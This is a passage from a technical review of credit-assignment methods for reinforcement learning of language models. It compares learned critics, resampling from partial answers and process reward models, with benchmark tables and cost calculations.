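Jintian Shao and co-authors (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that, with a single reward at the end of a long chain of reasoning, VAPO's critic will be poor at representing distant goals and at turning an overall prediction into guidance for individual steps. The second concern is reasonable. If a typical step changes the chance of success by 0.01, errors of 0.05 in the predictions before and after it will hide the effect, even if the critic predicts success well overall. But the objection applies to any critic that learns from outcomes, and it doesn't establish how large the errors are in practice.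 VAPO's results show that a model can still train well with a critic that has these weaknesses.

### Training on one rollout at a time

Unlike a group average, a value model can also evaluate a single rollout without comparing it to others. This matters most for agents, whose rollouts vary greatly in length. In ordinary training, all the rollouts in a batch must finish before the model updates, so many processors sit idle until the slowest rollout is done. *Asynchronous* training avoids this delay by generating rollouts continuously and using each one as it finishes.

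GRPO is poorly suited to asynchronous training because it cannot compute an advantage until the whole group has finished. If seven rollouts take five minutes and the eighth takes forty, the seven wait 35 minutes while the model keeps updating on other data, so they come from an outdated version of the model by the time they are used for training. Some real settings also provide feedback on only one attempt per prompt, so GRPO has no other attempts to compare it with.

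SAO therefore uses one rollout per prompt and a critic. Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on a large amount of data and update it twice for every policy update so that it can follow the policy. They also freeze its attention layers, which had produced unstable gradients. When an agent calls a tool, GAE skips the tool's reply and links the model's last token before the reply to its first token after it, so the critic's predictions within the reply don't affect the credit assigned to the model's tokens. SAO still gives each token its own value, unlike Turn-PPO, which treats a whole turn as one action.

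The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that activates about 3 billion for each token. For mathematics, the model could run Python. Both methods used 128 rollouts per update and discarded any token whose probability had changed too much since the rollout.

| Benchmark | GRPO with the same clipping | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8% | 74.8% |
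| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement over plain GRPO on AIME came from the clipping. Without it, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, with a last valid score of 84.2%. VAPO's recipe also collapsed in this setting, after about 90 steps.

SAO's remaining lead over GRPO reflects better credit assignment, fresher data and more varied problems, since its 128 rollouts come from 128 prompts and GRPO's come from only 16. To isolate the critic's effect, Hou and colleagues kept single rollouts but replaced the critic with the average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards. The score on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. The drop is large, although the average may be a weak substitute because its rewards come from older versions of the policy. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750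 billion parameters, also used SAO to train it for agent tasks.

### Reproducing SAO without its pretrained critic

SAO's pretrained value model is not public. Bai, Wang and colleagues (*Li²SAO*, 2026) tested how well the method works without it. They started the critic as a copy of the policy with a new output layer, trained it for ten steps and called this version of the method LiSAO. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for 500 steps on two versions of the same mathematics problems, one with a written solution and the other with up to 16 turns and a Python interpreter. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

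| Method | Written solution | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 67.0% | 64.6% |

GRPO scored higher on written solutions and LiSAO scored higher with tools, but each difference amounts to fewer than two problems out of 90. The gaps were much larger early in training. After 100 steps, LiSAO trailed GRPO by 9.9 percentage points on written solutions and by 6.0 with tools.

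Bai and colleagues attribute this slow start to an untrained critic. They measured its *explained variance*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic no better than a constant guess. When policy training began, it was about −3 on written solutions and −5 with tools, so the critic was adding noise. With tools, LiSAO fell behind immediately and caught up as the critic improved. On written solutions, however, it fell behind after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive, so an untrained critic cannot fully explain the lag. They suggest that finer credit adds little to the group average in a single written solution, whereas with tools it can separate a good plan from a later mistake.

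The full method, Li²SAO, starts with eight rollouts per problem and uses GRPO's advantages while the critic learns. During this phase, the critic predicts each reward minus the group's average, so it cannot reduce its error just by recognising easy problems, which would not help it tell good responses from bad ones. Once the critic reliably ranks successes above failures, training switches permanently to one rollout per problem. This happened at about step 140 in both settings.

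Bai and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter models to fix software bugs, with 256 rollouts per update. On SWE-bench Verified, the general model scored 24.6% with GRPO, 25.4% with LiSAO and 27.2% with Li²SAO. The coding model scored 52.8%, 53.2% and 54.2%. GSPO, a critic-free variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens, beat LiSAO on both models, with 25.8% and 53.6%. With long tool use, a critic that starts untrained is therefore competitive with group averages but not clearly better, and much of the benefit depends on how the critic's training begins.

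### Critics that see the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the critic the reference answer or other attempts at the same problem, and calls such a critic a *privileged value function*.

By the rule for baselines, the answer does not leak into the policy as long as the extra information gives the critic no information about the choice of the current token beyond what the preceding text already reveals. A reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the model wrote anything. Other rollouts of the same prompt, and their rewards, also meet it because the model generated them independently. The current rollout's own later tokens, its reward and any later feedback on it do not meet it. If the critic saw the reward, it could predict it exactly,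 so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

The guarantee covers λ = 1. Below that, the critic's errors can bias the update whether or not it sees the answer.

Giving a real critic the answer to a mathematics problem makes its task easier, although a perfect critic would gain nothing because the answer follows from the problem. In Sudoku, for example, a critic given the solved grid can check whether a partly filled grid can still succeed by comparing the two, instead of having to solve much of the puzzle.

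Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using λ = 1 throughout the main experiments. The privileged critic received the answer in Sudoku and in a mixture of reasoning puzzles. In a task that involved predicting programs' inputs and outputs, it received the three other responses in the group and their rewards. Training with the privileged critic produced the highest training reward in every setting, with the largest gain over an ordinary critic in Sudoku. The ordinary critic did worse than the group average in Sudoku and slightly worse in the program task. These are training rewards from two or three runs per setting, so they do not show how well the gains carry over to new kinds of problem.

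Better predictions do not always produce a better policy. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues compared an ordinary critic with a privileged one, which was given the correct answer. At the last token, the privileged critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards and the ordinary one 53%, yet the policies trained with them differed in accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096. The two critics predicted rewards almost equally well near the start of a response. Having the answer helped most at the end, when the model had few choices left to make.

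Venkatraman and colleagues also offer a safeguard against a poor critic. Their method, TETHER, uses the baseline

$$b = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} + \rho\, V(s_t),$$

where $\bar R_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. Training starts with ρ = 0, and ρ rises if the critic predicts rewards better than the group average does. The method fits ρ on earlier batches to keep a rollout's own reward out of its baseline. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one and remained behind it in Sudoku.

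Lowering λ slightly, from 1 to 0.999888, also raised the reward substantially on responses of up to 8,192 tokens, with or without privileged information. At that setting, about 40% of the final reward's weight still reaches the first token of an 8,192-token response. DeepSeek compared only 0.95 and 1, so it could not have seen a benefit from values just below 1.

### Making critics more stable

Qi and colleagues used a deliberately easy test to look for the causes of instability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already sometimes solve. A sound method should bring training accuracy close to 100% on these problems, so a failure suggests a problem with the algorithm.

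PPO failed the test even at λ = 1, where the critic cannot bias the update. It failed because it clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. A token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. Training became stable when the absolute change in probability was limited instead, so some failures that appear to come from the critic are unrelated to credit assignment.

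Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, this time because of the critic. Its output was unbounded, so it could predict 1.3 when the highest possible reward was 1. A correct answer would then receive an advantage of 1 − 1.3 = −0.3 and become less likely. Qi and colleagues fixed this by restricting predictions to the range of possible rewards. They also trained the critic on real outcomes, as VC-PPO does, and found that explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's accuracy, can mislead. When the training target included the critic's own earlier predictions, explained variance approached 1 because the critic was mostly predicting its own output, but the policy remained unstable.

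They also stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. When a model solves 99% of its problems and the baseline is accurate, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it makes every advantage about ten times larger at a point when updates should be shrinking.

The complete recipe, BPCO, uses one response per prompt. Qi and colleagues compared it with Dr. GRPO using 16 responses per prompt, with the same total number of rollouts and the same clipping for both. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems and with Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the two methods performed about equally with the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On open-ended tasks with a judge model, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. This comparison isolates the effect of the advantage estimates better than VAPO's comparison with DAPO, although BPCO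 again trains on 16 times as many different prompts per update.

Showing the critic the reference answer helped on the large problem set. On the set of 1,460 problems, it sped up training, but AIME 2025 accuracy peaked and declined sooner, a sign of overfitting. In the judged tasks, showing the critic the grading criteria improved its predictions but not the policy.

### What a critic costs

Qi et al. and Venkatraman et al. match the number of rollouts between methods, but not the computation. SAO freezes the attention layers of a full-size critic, which removes only part of the computation the critic needs. Asymmetric PPO, a method from 2025, replaces the full-size critic with several much smaller ones, each trained on a different share of the prompts. This reduces the computation further, but it depends on a small network being able to judge the work of a larger one. The Sudoku result suggests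 that this will be hard when judging a partial solution requires nearly solving the problem.

In asynchronous training, a critic can save more time than it uses. On eight A800 GPUs, Bai and colleagues needed 36.4 hours for 500 steps of GRPO on written solutions, using the faster of two ways to divide the GPUs between training and generation. LiSAO took 31.8 hours and Li²SAO 28.9, even though both also had to train a critic. With Python, the times were 39.6, 35.5 and 33.1 hours, in the same order. LiSAO and Li²SAO saved time by using each rollout as soon as it finished instead of waiting for the rest of its group.

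## The case for estimating credit by resampling from partway through an answer

Developers can estimate the chance of success from a given point in an answer by having the model finish the answer from there several times and counting the correct results. If six of nine continuations succeed, the estimated value of that point is 0.67. This removes the need to train a second network, a critic, to predict that chance, and the estimate is right on average because the continuations come from the current model. The method is practical for text because developers can feed the partial answer back in as a prompt, whereas most reinforcement-learning environments can only restart from the beginning.

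### How VinePPO works

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) replaced PPO's critic with estimates of this kind. Their method splits each answer into steps, mainly at line breaks and punctuation, and samples nine continuations from each boundary. A step's advantage is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The policy never trains on the continuations themselves. Apart from sampling error, the step advantages sum to the outcome minus the starting chance of success, so VinePPO only redistributes the outcome reward.

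In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the model had to find g(4). It should have solved f(x) = 4 for x, but in its second step it set out to compute f(4). That step received −0.6. The other steps received 0, because after this mistake the model never reached the right answer.

The researchers trained two models on school and competition mathematics, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both sets of problems, ahead of a carefully tuned PPO and GRPO. It also had higher test accuracy than the others at the same training accuracy, which is useful when good training problems are scarce. Each update took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer updates to match PPO's best result on MATH, the set of competition problems.

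| Model | PPO, seconds per update | VinePPO, seconds per update | Reduction in updates | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent, since 2.8 times fewer updates, each taking 1.9 times as long, reduce the total time by a factor of 1.5. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.9 rather than 3.0, so the average update times cannot be typical of the part of training that the comparison covers.

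### How badly the critic ranked steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked PPO's critic against the success rates of 256 continuations from each intermediate point, which they treated as the true values. With the larger model on MATH, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65% during training. Estimates from nine continuations were that close 70% to 90% of the time. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point, and for most of training the critic picked the best one about as often as random guessing would. The critic's errors grew towards the end of an answer, whereas resampling became more accurate there because the outcome was nearly settled.

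The critic's explained variance was still between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score high on this measure by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot compare two steps in the same problem.

The score for nine continuations also overstates the accuracy of the estimates. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both more than 0.05 away, so the estimate can never count as correct. The high score must therefore come from points where nearly all continuations succeed or nearly all fail.

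VinePPO's gain over PPO reflects finer credit as well as better value estimates. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the value estimates as the only difference between the two methods, but their tuned PPO used λ = 1, so its critic supplied only a baseline. VinePPO also replaces the outcome with the measured value after each step.

These results date from October 2024, before the repairs to critics that began with VC-PPO. The PPO recipe did not list value pretraining among its techniques. Qi and colleagues have since matched or beaten a group average using a critic and one response per prompt. *TPPO* (2026) has the critic predict a running total in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure), with the stated aim of improving credit without extra rollouts. The near-chance ranking is strong evidence against the critics of 2024, but a fair test today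 would compare resampling with a repaired critic.

### The price of nine continuations

Suppose an answer has ten steps, and the model writes nine continuations from each step, with an average length of half an answer. For every rollout, the model then generates the equivalent of 45 extra answers (10 × 9 × 0.5). VinePPO's updates took only two to five times as long as PPO's, partly because software can generate many continuations at once and partly because an update also includes the training computation.

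If steps stay the same size, the number of tokens generated grows with the square of the answer's length, because a longer answer has more points to test and longer continuations from each. A 20,000-token answer split into 30-token steps has about 670 of them. Sampling nine continuations from each step would take about 60 million tokens for a single rollout.

Nine continuations also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The standard error of a success rate $p$ from $K$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is 0.17 when $p$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 9. A step's credit is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is larger, about 0.24.

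| Continuations per point | Standard error of a success rate of 0.5 | Standard error of a step's credit | Added generation for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 5 answers |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 15 answers |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 45 answers |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1,280 answers |

With nine continuations per point, the effect of a step that changes the chance of success by 0.1 can't be distinguished from noise. It would take about 200 per point for the change to reach two standard errors.

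Neighbouring steps share a boundary, so an unlucky estimate there distorts the credit for both steps in opposite directions. When the model rewrote (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction, one routine line of algebra received −0.3 and the next received +0.4, though Kazemnejad and colleagues consider neither line wrong or insightful. A low estimate at the shared boundary would produce this pattern, but the model may also have been more likely to make a mistake at that point.

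Training can still work because these errors, unlike those of a biased critic, average out, so even one continuation per point gives the right update on average. In tests with the smaller model, accuracy rose as the number of continuations went from one to three to nine, and faster learning made up for the extra sampling.

Whether resampling is the best use of the extra generation depends on the step. When the chance of success is 50%, the variance of a step's credit is about 0.25 with uniform credit and 0.056 with nine continuations. Resampling therefore reduces the variance 4.5-fold but takes 46 times the generation, whereas averaging over 46 ordinary rollouts would reduce it 46-fold. Resampling does far better where the outcome is already settled, because all the continuations agree and the step receives exactly zero credit, while uniform credit still raises or lowers the probability of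 its tokens. Such steps may be common, since most of those that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured had little or no effect on the chance of success.

### Testing fewer points

Testing every step is wasteful if most steps change nothing. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the model's probabilities to decide where to divide an answer into segments. They call a token a *cutpoint* if the model gave it a low probability when generating it, since the answer could easily have gone another way there. Each segment contains the same number of cutpoints, usually five, and the method (SPO-chain) samples nine continuations at each segment boundary. It also applies a *probability mask*, which gives a segment's credit only to its low-probability tokens.

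With the 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the set of easier word problems, SPO-chain was more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time on generation. Placing a boundary after every two cutpoints worked only slightly better than after every five, but placing one after every hundred worked much worse. The mask had a large effect on its own.

| Method | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% |
| GRPO with the probability mask | 53.6% |
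| SPO-chain without the mask | 55.0% |
| SPO-chain | 56.7% |

SPO-chain scores 11 points higher than plain GRPO, but adding the mask to GRPO gains 7.9 of those points without extra continuations. Resampling adds the remaining 3.1 points over GRPO with the mask. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask directs credit to the tokens most likely to change the course of the reasoning, and that it may reduce overfitting.

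### Letting continuations share text

VinePPO and SPO-chain do not train on the continuations they sample. For longer reasoning, Guo and colleagues arrange the continuations in a tree and train on its branches. The model writes six openings, extends each in six ways and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete answers. A segment's value is the success rate of the answers that contain it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of its siblings. If the three layers were equally long, the tree would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 segments, compared with 648 in 216 separate answers. Credit is still coarse in the last layer, where each branch gets one advantage for all the text after the final fork.

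This version, SPO-tree, beat GRPO after equal training time with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and answers of about 2,000 tokens. Training then continued with answers of about 4,000 tokens. The final accuracy on 500 MATH problems depended heavily on the length limit at test time.

| Length limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
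| 4K tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead shrinks to less than one point when the model has room for long answers. The model seems mainly to have learned to reach its answers in fewer tokens.

Other designs differ in where they branch. *TreeRPO* (2025) branches at every step, while *TreeRL* (2025) branches at the tokens where the model is least certain. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) branches once, after the model has finished thinking, and samples several answers from each chain of thought. *TreeAdv* (2026) keeps the number of completed answers fixed and reports higher average accuracy with shorter answers, though mostly on mathematics and with Qwen models.

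*CATPO* (2026) points out that trees, like GRPO's groups, waste computation when all the answers succeed or all fail. A small tree also gives an unreliable average, which is why *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines comparisons within each tree with comparisons across all the trees for a prompt. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) describes how standard training reprocesses a shared opening for every answer that contains it, so the savings in generation do not carry over to training unless developers build the software to reuse the work.

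Building a tree doesn't always require extra sampling. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, sample an ordinary group of answers and look for openings that several of them share. Their method, TEMPO, corrects the credit at tokens where these answers diverge and is otherwise the same as GRPO. *LEAF* (2026) uses the same idea and groups answers only when their text so far is identical. But answers soon diverge. If two answers have a 95% chance of sharing each next token, the chance that they still match after 100 tokens is 0.6%, so nearly all the finer credit goes to the opening.

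### Blanking out parts of the answer

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credit without sampling any continuations. On tasks such as summarising, where a reward model scores the text, it measures how the score changes when parts of the answer are missing. It then divides the credit using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose phrase A alone scores 1, phrase B alone scores 2 and both together score 5. A contributes 1 if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so it receives 2. B contributes 2 if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so it receives 3.

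The credits always sum to the full score, so SCAR also redistributes the reward. But calculating them exactly for 20 phrases requires scoring about a million combinations. Cao and colleagues therefore group words into phrases or sentences and use an approximation, the Owen value, for which the computation grows only with the square of the number of parts.

| Task | Reward at the end only | Reward spread evenly | SCAR |
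|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These are scores from the reward model that SCAR trained against. A separate judge model preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its responses to instructions 56.3% of the time. On summaries, assigning credit to individual tokens took so much computation that it produced less reward per GPU hour than a less compute-intensive method based on the reward model's attention weights. Assigning credit to phrases produced more reward per GPU hour than the attention-based method.

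SCAR needs a reward model to give sensible scores to text with parts missing, but reward models are normally trained on complete responses. A poor score for such text moves credit to the wrong phrase, although the total stays correct. Cao and colleagues accept that the method may not suit mathematics, where a checker tests only the final answer.

### Whether a re-fed prompt restores the same state

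Resampling relies on a partial answer restoring the model to the state it was in when it wrote that text, which happens only approximately. While generating, the model stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. When the text is given back as a prompt, the software recomputes those results in larger blocks and adds the numbers in a different order. Rounding then slightly changes the next token's probabilities, which can change the continuation when two tokens are almost equally likely.

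In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect on grade-school mathematics. He chose tokens where the model had a close second choice, swapped in that choice and compared the success rates of continuations from both versions. He ran this comparison from the stored cache, repeated it from the cache with the same random seeds, and ran it again by feeding the text back in. In the main experiment, with four continuations per version, the re-fed estimates disagreed with the first set about whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 33.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for the repeat from the cache.

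That second figure is the *noise floor*, the disagreement that remains when nothing is deliberately changed. It ranged from 9% to 23% over six set-ups, and re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points. Few estimates flipped from positive to negative, and most disagreements were moves to or from zero. The errors averaged about zero, so they do little harm to methods like VinePPO that average over many tokens and rollouts.

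They matter more to researchers who pick out individual "critical" tokens. A repeat run takes one extra batch and shows how many of the selected tokens would change anyway. Matteson also found that software whose arithmetic does not depend on how requests are batched removed every disagreement in the one configuration he tested, but it ran more slowly. He develops a tool for saving model states, but the experiments did not use it. For agents, Zhang adds that files, web pages and other parts of the environment must be restored along with the model.

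### When resampling is worth the generation

The case for resampling over a learned critic is strongest when answers are short, checking them takes little compute and the critic is unreliable. A new critic may add noise for many updates, as Bai and colleagues found with LiSAO, whereas resampled values are right on average from the first update. Resampling also saves memory by removing the critic, which, together with its optimiser, needed 112 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model in VinePPO's experiments.

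On long tasks, a critic has the advantage because it can value every point in a single pass over the text, while resampling has to write the rest of the answer repeatedly. If generation takes 80% of the GPU time in ordinary training, generating 46 times as much would multiply total GPU time by about 37. For an agent, each continuation would also need its own copy of the environment. The same compute could instead be used for a much larger batch, which was often enough for GRPO to catch up with PPO in experiments by Wei and colleagues.

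Developers can still use resampling on long tasks to check a critic's predictions, by sampling many continuations from a few points. They also use it to label training data for process reward models. This spreads the compute used for the continuations over all the answers the model later scores.

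## The case for process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) learns from labelled steps and can then score every step of a new answer in one pass, without resampling. It can also evaluate whether the reasoning is sound, which a check of the final answer can't do.

### Choosing among finished answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on each step (process feedback) with feedback on the final answer (outcome feedback) on grade-school math problems. The two led to similar final-answer accuracy, and outcome feedback needed fewer labels. But process feedback, or something that approximated it, helped reduce *trace error*, meaning mistakes in the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete check exists, and process feedback in most other cases.

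A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. People labeled each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the PRM was trained only on the labels up to the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The PRM learned to predict the probability that each step is correct, and it scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities. For comparison, the researchers also trained an *outcome reward model* (ORM), which predicts only whether the final answer is right.

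They then had a model write many solutions to each problem and checked the solution each reward model ranked highest. The PRM's choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, and its lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions. On 234 recent exam questions with 100 solutions each, the PRM's choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

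The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which a PRM and an ORM trained on the same solutions, labelled by the large PRM. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. The ORM improved when its labels came from the large PRM instead of a check of the final answer, because the large PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

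None of this showed that a PRM helps in training. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, each answer is already marked right or wrong, so a PRM improves credit assignment only if it can distinguish between the steps within an answer. Choosing among answers is a poor test of that ability. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained several kinds of PRM on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Among them, PQM was better than SCAN at finding the first mistake (38.1 against 29.1 on a scale of 0 to 100) but worse at choosing answers (52.0% against 54.2%).

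Training also moves the model towards whatever the PRM scores highly, including text unlike anything in the labelled data. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using the product of a strong PRM's step scores as the reward, instead of the answer check. The model solved 14.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 39.8% for ordinary GRPO.

### Labels from people and from continuations

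Human labels are expensive, so Lightman and colleagues looked for the solutions that would be most useful for training the PRM. They mainly showed people solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step. In a simulation with the large PRM as labeller, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as this kind of selection.

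*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) labels steps without human annotators. After each step, a model writes several continuations. The "hard" label marks the step as good if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer, while the "soft" label is the share that do. The method is similar to VinePPO's, but it uses the results to train a PRM instead of using them once. PPO with the resulting step rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, though PPO with an outcome reward would have produced some of that improvement.

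Hard labels can mark mistaken steps as good and correct steps as bad. Suppose the model writes eight continuations from each step, and a step is labelled good if at least one succeeds. A mistaken step from which the model recovers 10% of the time has a 57% chance of being labelled good. If the problem is so hard that the model solves it only 5% of the time from a correct step, that step has a 66% chance of being labelled bad. The label also depends on which model writes the continuations, since a stronger one recovers from more mistakes and solves more hard problems.

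The quality of the step labels used to train a process reward model (PRM) seems to affect how well it finds mistakes. *ProcessBench* tests whether a judge can find the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none, and its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists two PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels scores 56.5, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's automatically generated labels scores 28.9. The two datasets also differ in their problems and solutions, so label quality may not explain the whole gap.

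Part of the gap also exists because the labels mean different things. People marked whether a step was correct, while Math-Shepherd measured whether a model could still reach the correct answer after it.

### Correctness, chance of success or progress

A step score can measure whether the step is correct, how likely success is after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. The choice matters a lot for the failed four-step solution from the beginning, which started with a 0.5 chance of success and had its decisive error in the third step.

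| Step | Correctness | Chance of success after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | 2 | 1.3 | −0.5 |

An advantage of correctness is that it does not depend on which model continues the solution, but a correct step can be useless. If the model restates the problem after step 1, the restatement scores 1 for correctness, 0.6 for the chance of success, and 0 for progress. A training algorithm that adds up either of the first two scores across steps therefore rewards padding.

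Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue for progress in *Rewarding Progress*, but they measure it with a second model, the *prover*. If the policy is $\pi$ and the prover is $\mu$, the credit for a step $a$ taken from state $s$ is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

The first term is the policy's own expected reward after the step, which can be estimated from the outcome during training. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is the change in the prover's chance of success. A network called a *process advantage verifier* learns from the prover's continuations to predict this change.

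If the prover were the policy itself, its advantage would differ from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ only by a baseline. The second term would then only multiply the average update from $Q^\pi$ alone by $1+\alpha$, much like a higher learning rate.

A useful prover must succeed after good steps and fail after bad ones. A prover that is too strong recovers from every mistake, and one that is too weak fails regardless of the step, so both give progress scores close to zero. The prover must also broadly agree with the policy about which steps are good, or its scores will favor steps that the policy can't build on. One suitable prover is the policy itself, given several attempts and counted as successful if at least one of them succeeds.

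| Policy's chance of success before and after a step | Policy's progress | Progress of a prover with four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 → 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.16 |
| 0.80 → 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.002 |

This prover gives a useful step in a hard problem three times as much credit as the policy would, but gives almost no credit to a useful step in an easy problem. It therefore encourages steps that the policy can't yet use reliably. The theory in *Rewarding Progress* also allows the prover to be weaker than the policy, as long as the prover distinguishes between the policy's steps.

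Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics. They report that training with progress rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with a learned outcome reward model, and gave more than 6% higher accuracy. This comparison did not include an exact answer check combined with the later fixes to GRPO. The sample-efficiency figure also leaves out the continuations needed to train the verifier.

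Exact progress scores only redistribute the outcome reward, since over a whole answer they add up to the final reward minus the prover's chance of success at the start. But because the prover's progress differs from the policy's, the average update doesn't follow the gradient of the outcome reward alone. The method introduces this bias to improve exploration.

### Learning step scores from final answers

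Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoid step labels altogether in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, the paper that introduced PRIME. Their *implicit PRM* is a language model $\pi_\phi$ trained alongside a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its score for token $y_t$ is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $y_{<t}$ is the prompt and all earlier tokens. A token scores above zero if the trained model considers it more likely than the reference does. To train the implicit PRM, the algorithm adds up the scores of all tokens, converts the sum into a probability of success and compares it with the answer's actual result, right or wrong.

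The formula gives meaningful scores to partial answers because the token scores up to any point add up to

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right],$$

where $r_\phi(y)$ is the total score of a complete answer and the average is over the ways in which the reference model might finish. To see why, note that $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole answer. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's continuations cancels everything after token $t$ and leaves the ratio for the opening. The running total is therefore a kind of value estimate, weighted towards the best continuations, and each token's score is the change it makes to that estimate.

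PRIME updates the implicit PRM throughout training. The policy writes a batch of answers, the checker marks them, and PRIME uses the marks to update the PRM. The policy then learns from both the token scores and the outcome reward, each compared with those of other answers to the same prompt. Without frequent updates to the PRM, the policy would drift towards answers unlike those the PRM was trained on. The token scores still add a learned reward, because their sum is the PRM's estimate of success and not the actual result.

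Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with process rewards added to outcome rewards. They report 2.5 times the sample efficiency of outcome rewards alone and a 6.9% improvement in performance. The baseline was RLOO, a critic-free method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

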